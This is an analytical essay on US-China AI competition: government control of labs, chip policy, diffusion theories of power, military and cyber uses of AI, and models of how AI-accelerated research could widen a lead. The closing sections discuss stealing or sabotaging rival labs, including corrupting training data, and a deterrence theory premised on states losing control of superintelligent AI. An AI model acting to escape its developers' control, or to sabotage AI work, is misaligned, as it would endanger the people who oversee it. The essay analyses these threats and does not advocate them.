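China has openly required approval for longer. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering most chatbots to the public. Under technical guidance from 2024, they should test each model with at least 2,000 questions and make sure that it refuses at least 95 per cent of those on forbidden subjects. The rules mainly concern content, especially political content, and do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. These requirements are public, while the US government keeps secret how it reviews models with dangerous abilities.

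Beijing's control over chip purchases is the clearest evidence that it can overrule its companies. The government kept out most of the H200s that Chinese companies wanted, holding back its own developers to protect demand for Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had also encouraged DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt to train on Huawei's processors.

The state also plans where data centres are built. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which moves data centres to regions with cheap electricity. Huawei's Horinger campus is in one of these hubs. The government wants to link such sites so that customers can rent capacity across the country. Little public evidence shows how much of this capacity frontier developers use, and the high vacancy rates in Chinese data centres suggest that officials find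 it easier to get sites built than to fill them.

There is even less evidence on the Communist Party's influence inside AI companies. Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. These examples show that the party can watch companies from within and punish their owners, but not that it decides what a laboratory trains or releases. Unlike American companies, Chinese companies rarely sue their government, so few court records show who asked for what. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company is obeying, agreeing or bargaining in private.

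### What companies can do to governments

The US government buys frontier models instead of building them, which gives their developers some leverage. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where Anthropic received its ultimatum. In August, while the government was still defending its ban in court, it was discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Officials also cannot test a model under the executive order unless its developer gives them access.

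Companies also influence the rules. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule after the industry protested, and it allowed H200 sales to China while Nvidia's Jensen Huang was campaigning for access to the market. Trump also intervened on Huang's behalf after the Megaspeed affair. None of this proves that lobbying decided the outcome. The administration also wanted a share of Nvidia's revenue, and it acted against the company's interests when it restricted the H20 in 2025 and chip rentals in November 2026.

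Refusing military work gives a company less power over a government when competitors are ready to take the contract. A refusal would matter much more if only one company had a model good enough for the task, or if the leading developers all insisted on the same limits. Both situations would become more likely if OpenAI and Anthropic came to use most of the world's computing power.

### Proposals for a national project

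Some people want the government to take much closer control. In November 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that the government would be running such a project by 2027 or 2028. The closest thing so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to connect federal supercomputers and scientific data, but it does not put the frontier laboratories under government control.

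A national project could pool computing power. At the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together used 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The formula for other gaps in computing power converts this advantage into time:

months gained = 12 × ln 3.5 ÷ ln g

Pooling the developers' chips would gain the project about five and a half months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and nearly 14 months if it grows threefold. The project would gain this time only once, and only if it used all the pooled chips as efficiently as OpenAI uses its own. In practice it would gain less, because the developers need many of those chips to serve customers, whose payments help finance more chips.

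A government that drove private investors away would also find it hard to replace their spending. Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 per cent of American GDP. By comparison, NASA's entire budget at the height of the Apollo programme was about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

Supporters also argue that a state project would be better protected against theft and misuse. Government security might well be stronger than a company's, but a single project would also concentrate the work in one place for attackers to target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raises this concern even about the voluntary framework, because the framework gathers sensitive details of several developers' models in federal systems.

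Another argument is that elected governments should make military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, and many people who dislike his methods would agree with the principle. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes these decisions. But a supplier that declines some work does not have a veto if the government can go elsewhere, as it did in February. The argument would be much stronger if a single company had an indispensable model.

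### Speed, concentrated power and checks

Opponents of state control warn that it will slow American companies down. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases could hand Chinese developers a victory. So far the delays have been short. GPT-5.6's general release was delayed by 12 days, and Anthropic lost less than three weeks. Even the full 30 days would be an eighth to a quarter of China's present lag of four to eight months, and a laboratory can use a model for its own research before releasing it. A national project poses a greater risk to speed because it would end competition among American laboratories and much of their private funding.

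The cases support the fear of concentrated power much more strongly. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a new model before an election, or delays a model from a company that competes with the president's friends. Those abuses are hypothetical, but a court has already found that the government tried to punish an AI company for its opinions. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 that merging the West's leading AI projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would put too much power in too few hands. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, Anthropic could refuse to help with mass surveillance because it was a separate company, whereas the staff of a government project would have had to disobey orders or resign.

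Companies are not a reliable check either, since the government can turn to another company with fewer objections. Courts provide firmer protection, but they are slow. The California court gave its final judgment six months after the ban, while the June export order was in force for less than three weeks. The Commerce Department did not have to consult other departments or publish its evidence to issue that order.

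Some of the government's critics would still let it block a model. Anthropic supports such a power under a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under rules like these, Commerce could still have restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to disclose the restriction and be ready to defend it in court.

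## How does a lead in AI turn into military and economic power?

A government that can direct its AI companies still has to put their models to use, for example to break codes, inform generals or make factories more productive. One account in Washington is that power goes to the country that builds the best model first, while a competing account is that it goes to the country that uses good models in the most places. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* calls the first a sprint and the second a marathon, and argues that the United States is wrongly preparing for the sprint.

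The two accounts lead to different policies. A government that believes in the sprint will guard its laboratories' secrets and concentrate chips in the biggest training runs, while one that believes in the marathon will train engineers and help hospitals and manufacturers use existing models. China's lag of four to eight months matters a great deal in a sprint but very little in a contest that lasts decades.

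### The best model or the widest use

The idea of a sprint resembles an older theory of how countries rise. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of that theory, which holds that a great power becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Britain's leading sectors were textiles and steam engines, and on this view frontier AI models would be the leading sector of the 2020s.

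Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects this theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Their effect on a country's productivity depends on how widely people use them:

productivity gain ≈ share of work that uses the technology × saving on that work

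Suppose the leading country's model cuts the cost of a task by 30 per cent, but people use it for only 10 per cent of the economy's work. The overall gain is 3 per cent. A rival that uses an older model for 25 per cent of its work, and saves 20 per cent on each task, gains 5 per cent. The example leaves out tasks that only the better model can do, and the sprint account depends on those tasks.

Ding argues that a technology spreads fastest in countries with good "skill infrastructure", meaning schools and training systems that produce many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, not just a few brilliant inventors.

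### Ding's historical cases

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions, as Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) recount in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with Ding's reply. In the first, British mechanics' institutes taught engineering at evening lectures, and factory machinery spread through many trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies adopted computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Japan is the most useful case for telling the theories apart, because the leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States.

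The Soviet Union shows that a country can be good at inventing technology but poor at adopting it. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay based on Ding's research, the Soviet Union led the world in research spending as a share of output by 1970 and was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One comparison of nine areas of technology ranked it the most successful at pioneering innovations and the least successful at adopting them across the economy.

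*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that people overestimate China in the same way. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of digital technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2020 and 2021, only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. Both figures are old for AI, and the second does not show how many engineers each university trained.

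### Objections to the diffusion theory

Drezner accepts that earlier writers paid too much attention to leading sectors, but objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general. Ding replies that researchers can estimate this from patents, by counting the fields in which a technology is mentioned. Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics, since few politicians will have a reason to act on a shift in power that begins decades before anyone notices it. Ding answers that politicians can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would join the American pool of engineers.

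In the same set of reviews, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well. They also ask whether dependence on foreign suppliers can hold back diffusion. For AI it clearly can, because a Chinese hospital needs chips every time it runs a model, and the US government can restrict the supply. Steam engines, by contrast, spread wherever people could build and repair them.

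David Kang raises a simpler objection, which is that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. China has four times as many people as the United States and needs only a quarter of its output per head. Ding replies that a large, poor population uses up resources that the state could otherwise spend on power, and prefers a measure that combines a country's GDP with its GDP per head. The usual method is to multiply them. China's GDP is about 65 per cent of America's, so its score as a share of the American one is:

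0.65 × (0.65 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.11

Ding's figures for Japan at its peak, 71 per cent of American GDP and 85 per cent of American GDP per head, multiply to a score of 0.60. But Japan had only about half of America's population, so the two figures cannot be based on the same prices. Adjusting for the cost of living lowers Japan's score to about 0.35 and raises China's present score to about 0.4. Ding's claim that China has further to go than Japan did therefore depends on using market exchange rates.

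### Several races at once

Some analysts avoid choosing between the two accounts by dividing the competition into parts. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND, distinguishes five races: to innovate, to use AI in national security, to use it in the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. Kahl and Mitre consider the United States narrowly ahead in the first and in a much weaker position in the others. Mitre returned to the question in a *Foreign Affairs* essay in December 2026. RealClearPolitics' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) introduces that essay with the words "America's struggle to convert tech breakthroughs into a real lead".

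Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as robots and cars (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). These priorities are partly a choice and partly a result of having fewer chips and less money.

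Ding and Chan agree that adoption matters but give different impressions of how well China is doing at it. Ding relies on how slowly Chinese businesses took up earlier digital tools, while Chan relies on government priorities, robot production and the popularity of Chinese models abroad. Chan's evidence does not refute Ding's, because a country can export a popular model that its own factories barely use.

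### Cyber operations and code-breaking

Cyber operations fit the sprint account best. A software flaw or a weakness in a cipher is valuable to an attacker until the victim fixes it. A state that finds one first can use it the same day, without retraining an army or rebuilding a factory.

AI systems began to find such weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two in the 1024-bit version of RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one bypasses older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. American standards have advised against keys this short for more than a decade, so the two weaknesses mainly endanger old equipment. The weaknesses behind the NSA's request to OpenAI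 and Anthropic remain secret, and the companies say that these pose no immediate threat to the public.

A short lead in code-breaking can also expose old messages, because intelligence agencies can record encrypted messages that they cannot yet read. An agency that had sole use of a new method for a few weeks could decrypt years of a rival's stored correspondence, and the rival could not undo the loss by switching to a better cipher.

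Software flaws can stay useful to an attacker long after a lead in AI has ended. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), RAND's Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 tools for attacking flaws that the software's makers did not know about. The tools worked for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 6 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. On those figures, a state with a six-month lead could build a stockpile that lasted for years. But the figures come from a time when people, not AI, searched for flaws. If a rival gets an equally good model six months later, it may find the same flaws, and so may the companies that repair them. AI could therefore enlarge the stockpile but cause each tool in it to stop working sooner.

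The rise in ordinary attacks in 2026 fits the diffusion account better. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think many of the October breaches involved AI.

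Defence also depends on diffusion. An intelligence service can attack with one excellent model and a small team, but every hospital, water company and ministry has to patch its own systems. A country with the best model could therefore still be easy to attack.

### Armed forces

To win battles with a better AI model, an army also needs data from sensors and a network that reaches the front. Its staff need to know when to trust the model, and it needs rules about who may act on the model's advice.

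The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps shows how large the benefit of AI can be and how long it takes to obtain. The corps uses the Maven Smart System, which gathers data from satellites, drones and other sources to help staff choose targets. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that about 20 people using it could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017, and the corps had been running exercises with AI since 2020. The comparison measures how many targets the staff could handle in exercises, not whether they chose better ones or whether the corps would win more battles.

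By 2026 American forces were using commercial language models in war. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. The strikes came within hours of President Trump's order to stop using the company's products. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase them out, which suggests that a military can sign with a new supplier much faster than it can replace a model its staff already use.

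Wider military use of AI will be harder. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, an August 2026 GovAI paper, the former army aviation officer Jake Steckler finds that AI is playing a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but he expects slower progress with physical systems such as autonomous drones. He groups the barriers into organisational, technical and operational. Kahl and Mitre add that national security agencies buy technology slowly and do not get early access to the newest models. The military also has to adapt products it did not commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

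Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage here because its policy of civil-military fusion requires companies to share technology with the armed forces. There is much more public evidence of Chinese interest in military AI than of its use in the field. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's models, and that researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds. Both claims came from the developers. Baptista reported in July 2026, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that Chinese researchers had also used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence.

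China's armed forces face their own obstacles to using AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) examined 59 articles by Chinese defence specialists, who worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether officers could trust the systems. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. It also has to decide how much authority to give AI. Lim's *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) suggests that the long-standing promise in the military's official newspaper that AI will not replace commanders may no longer hold.

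Faster integration can outweigh a lead in models. Suppose the American military takes three years to put a new model into service and the Chinese military takes two. If Chinese models are six months behind, Chinese soldiers will be using technology two and a half years behind the American frontier, while American soldiers will be using technology three years behind it. The Chinese military would have the better model in the field even though Chinese laboratories were still behind. These delays are hypothetical, but small differences in them can easily exceed the present capability lag.

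Skill at using AI may also be harder to copy than the AI itself. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can distil the public models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the systems themselves. But distillation would not give them the classified data or the years of exercises that made Maven useful.

### Adoption and productivity

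American businesses have adopted AI quickly, but most use it lightly. A quarter of them use it, including more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier.

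The productivity gain has been correspondingly small. In a late-2024 survey published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4 per cent of their hours. The average saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4 per cent. These are workers' own estimates, from before companies had today's agents, and saved time raises output only if people use it for other work.

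Chinese figures on AI use measure different things. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. That count includes anyone who uses a free chat app, so it is a poor measure of use in factories and offices. In August 2025 the government's AI Plus plan set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests less use by businesses, although low prices explain some of the gap.

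China looks much stronger in manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American ones about 34,000. These figures appear to contradict Ding, who listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. But China also has roughly 100 million factory workers, about eight times as many as the United States, so the two countries installed robots at a similar rate per worker. Most of these robots also repeat fixed movements and don't need a frontier model. Chan expects China's supply chains for batteries, sensors and electric cars to help it build more capable robots that would need one. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

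National statistics cannot yet show which country gets more from AI. Output per worker grew by about 5 per cent in China and 3 per cent in the United States in 2024, but China started from a far lower level and was still catching up for reasons unrelated to AI. The figures are consistent with an American lead in office work and software and a Chinese lead in the scale of factory automation. The August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* questions whether American economic success with AI is inevitable. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* summarises a similar view from Michael Mazarr, who argues that leading countries will also need to cut bureaucracy and teach AI skills throughout society.

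### Computing power as a workforce

Widespread use also requires chips. An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that American companies can absorb the enormous computing costs of serving customers in ways that Chinese competitors cannot easily match. As models begin to carry out whole tasks, this capacity starts to resemble a workforce, and the number of AI workers a country can run at once is:

workers = operations per second available ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second for each worker)

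Suppose both countries use a model the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and so needs about 98 billion operations per token. If memory delays limit an H100 to 10 per cent of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, it can process about 1,000 tokens a second. If each AI worker processes 50 tokens a second, one H100 supports 20 of them.

Including rented and smuggled chips, the United States had about 14.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and China had 2.6 million. If each country devoted a tenth of them to AI workers, the United States could run about 30 million at once and China about 5 million. The totals depend heavily on the assumptions, and an AI worker is not equivalent to a person. It works around the clock and writes much faster, but may fail at things that any employee could do. The ratio between the countries is more informative,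 though it changes too:

| Change to the example | American advantage in AI workers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 to 1 |
| China's model needs half as many operations per token | 2.9 to 1 |
| China devotes a fifth of its chips to AI workers | 2.9 to 1 |
| Both of these | 1.4 to 1 |
| Only successful work counts, at the two countries' scores for rewriting programs | 11 to 1 |

The last row uses CAISI's PortBench results, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 80 per cent of attempts and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 42 per cent. A better model therefore multiplies the value of every chip, most of all on hard tasks. On easy tasks, where both models succeed, an efficient model could let China make up for much of its chip shortage. This helps explain the Chinese emphasis on efficiency that Chan describes.

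Such a workforce could change which countries have an advantage. CSET's *National Power After AI* compares AI to the railways, which made steel more valuable to the countries that had it. If machines can do much of the work that now needs educated people, chips and electricity become more valuable and a large population less so. The United States has about 170 million workers and China more than 700 million. In the example, AI workers add 18 per cent to the American workforce and less than 1 per cent to the Chinese one, which weakens Kang's argument from population.

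AI workers might also weaken Ding's argument. In their review, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication could drive its spread. An agent that could connect itself to a company's databases and rewrite the company's old software would reduce the need for the engineers on whom Ding's theory depends. The best model might then also spread fastest, and the two accounts would lead to the same answer. But a hospital would still have to give the agent access to patients' records and decide who was responsible for its mistakes, and more computing power would not speed up those decisions. AI workers could also extend a lead by doing AI research.

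### Influence through exported models

A country can also gain influence when foreigners use its AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks has defined winning as having 80 per cent of the world use American AI technology. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) argues more broadly that AI affects a state's power through its military force, its resources and its ability to understand and adapt to events.

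Chinese companies have spread their models mainly by giving them away. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that developers have built more new versions from the Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family. American companies use these models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast and cheap.

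Download counts exaggerate Chinese influence, because software can download the same model thousands of times automatically. A company that dislikes the next version can also keep the old one or move to a competitor. Beijing cannot switch off a model that runs on someone else's computers, so an open-weight model gives it no chokepoint. The influence is subtler, as developers become used to Chinese tools, some customers go on to rent Chinese cloud services, and the models may repeat their makers' political assumptions. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can check the result.

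Cloud services create more dependence, because the supplier runs the hardware and can end the service. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are all expanding their AI services abroad, especially in emerging markets. Kahl and Mitre argue that market forces steer American investment towards wealthy partners, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America open to subsidised Chinese systems that are "good enough". They fear that China will export surveillance and censorship along with these systems. China's shortage of chips limits how quickly it can expand abroad, since its own companies cannot use the servers it installs for foreign customers.

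American companies mostly sell access to closed models, which gives Washington more control over users. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, customers around the world lost access within hours. The damage was limited because few hospitals, power grids or armies yet depend on frontier AI. Similar orders will do more harm as they come to rely on it, but each order also gives foreign customers another reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model in reserve.

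## Would a lead of a few months be decisive, and how might a rival respond?

For most technologies, a lead of four to eight months would hardly matter. Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley think AI is different because it can do AI research. They expect the leading country to improve its models faster and faster, until its rival can no longer catch up.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". For a lead of a few months to become decisive in this sense, AI would have to speed up research enough for the leader to get further ahead, and the rival would have to fail to catch up by copying. The leader would also have to turn its better models into power over the rival before the rival found a way to counter them. This last condition is hard to meet.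 The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. China now has nuclear weapons, so an American lead in AI would probably not be decisive unless it also enabled the United States to stop China from using them.

### How a six-month lead could widen or close

Suppose the leader is G months ahead, where one month means the progress that the follower now makes in a month through its own research. Each month the lead changes by:

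change in G = a + bG − cG

Here a is the extra progress the leader makes because it has more compute. The leader also gains extra speed, b, from each month of lead, because better models help more with research. The follower closes a share of the gap, c, each month by copying, which includes reading papers, distillation and theft.

Parrack estimates that an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since researchers cannot split all their work into parallel tasks. That makes a about 0.9. It also implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A METR study of Anthropic suggests that b is between 3 and 7 per cent, and the table uses 5 per cent. Nobody has measured c. The table starts from a six-month lead:

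| Case | a | b | c | Lead after a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute, AI speeds up research | 0 | 5% | 0 | 11 |
| Leader has more compute, AI does not speed up research | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Leader has more compute, AI speeds up research | 0.9 | 5% | 0 | 25 |
| The same, but the follower copies | 0.9 | 5% | 25% | 4.6 |
| Equal compute, each advance makes the next one harder | 0 | −5% | 0 | 3.2 |

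In the first case the gap in capability nearly doubles, but the follower accelerates in the same way as the leader and still reaches each new level the same number of months later. Faster research makes those months more valuable, though. When the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead can do tasks about three times as long. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, it could do tasks ten times as long.

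The lead grows in calendar time only if the leader is also faster than its rival at the same level of capability, which is why compute matters so much. But copying can cancel even a large advantage. With the table's values for a and b, a follower that closes 20 per cent of the gap each month holds the lead at exactly six months. The American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023, so copying at roughly that rate may already be happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If better defences halved the rate of copying to 10 per cent, the lead would grow to 11 or 12 months within a year and eventually level off at 18.

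### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence of acceleration comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months for the length of tasks AI models can complete. That is shorter than the average of 4.2 months since March 2025, so progress may have sped up, but the comparison is rough because METR added harder tasks along the way.

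From August to October 2026, a small METR team also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

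Those figures give the estimate of b. If Anthropic's pace doubled, AI help added about 0.8 times the old pace. Over the same year, the company must have made progress that would have taken 12 to 24 months at the old pace, so each month's worth of that progress increased its speed by 3 to 7 per cent of the old pace.

The finding is less certain than the headline suggests. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4-fold when it included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

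According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company says that AI has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, the stage at which it could design and build its successor without people, and that reaching this stage is not inevitable.

An eightfold rise in code and a twofold rise in progress are compatible if coding is only part of the work. When a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

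speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If writing code used to take 57 per cent of researchers' time, making it eight times as fast would double their overall pace. Even if coding took no time at all, their pace would rise only to 2.3 times the original, because the other 43 per cent of their work would take as long as before. This example illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the actual effect, because producing more code is not the same as coding faster.

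AI has not yet taken over the part of the work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

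The compute needed for experiments is another possible limit, because a laboratory that can run a million AI researchers still has to test their ideas on a fixed number of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Extra researchers could easily substitute for compute in one version of their model, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Four laboratories are too small a sample to establish which version is right.

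A shortage of compute for experiments would make runaway progress less likely by weakening the feedback from better models, but it would not help China. The advantage of having more chips would remain, as in the table's second case. A shortage of good judgement would help China more, since extra chips do little to relieve it. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

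### Why the disagreement matters for chip policy

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a lasting lead. It described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has stopped smuggling, offshore renting and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has not stopped these practices, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

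The first scenario is consistent with the growth model if copying falls sharply. But in the second, China comes out ahead with slightly worse AI models, which undermines the idea that the better model always wins. Anthropic asserts that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". That may be true of hacking tools, but armed forces have taken years to absorb other uses of AI. The policies Anthropic recommends would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

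Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees. According to Rhodium Group, he and others in the industry regard self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. Nvidia also has an obvious interest in that view, because it weakens the case for restricting sales.

According to Rhodium Group, the right chip policy depends on how soon research is fully automated and how quickly the effects build up. If full automation is months away and gives the front-runner a decisive lead, every chip that reaches China before then could matter, and Washington should tighten controls immediately. If the effects build up gradually, Washington has time to trade some of its lead for revenue and for Chinese dependence on American hardware. Rhodium describes self-improvement as a spectrum, which makes the choice harder because no single event will mark the start of the critical period.

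The evidence lies between the two positions. If METR is right that research speed doubled in a year, that is more than ordinary progress. But it has not yet produced a steadily growing lead, and a lead of a few months is not decisive while copying keeps it from widening. The evidence for Anthropic's view would be stronger if Chinese models kept falling further behind even while China's access to chips did not change.

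### Theft, sabotage and Taiwan

A government that believed its rival was about to pull away could steal the rival's model, which would close the gap at once. Parrack, citing RAND, says that American laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state, and that a lead China could copy overnight is an illusion. But a single theft would not close the gap for good. With the table's values for a and b and no further copying, the leader would rebuild a six-month lead in about six months. To stay level, the follower would have to keep stealing, or steal something that improved its own research.

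Sabotage would slow the leader down instead. An attacker could corrupt training data, damage software or cut the power to a data centre. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. The attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. A sabotaged laboratory could likewise restart from a saved copy of its model, which it would then guard better.

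China could also put pressure on Taiwan to cut off America's supply of new chips. A blockade would not affect chips already installed, so it could not stop a breakthrough that was only weeks away. But the world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If America's stock would otherwise grow at that rate, six months without new deliveries would leave it with 55 per cent of the computing power it would have had. On Parrack's estimate, research would then run about a quarter slower. Beijing would be risking a war, and an economic loss larger than America's, to cause that slowdown.

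### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a data company, at the time. They assume that a state racing for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, endangers its rivals. The state may dominate them if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the AI.

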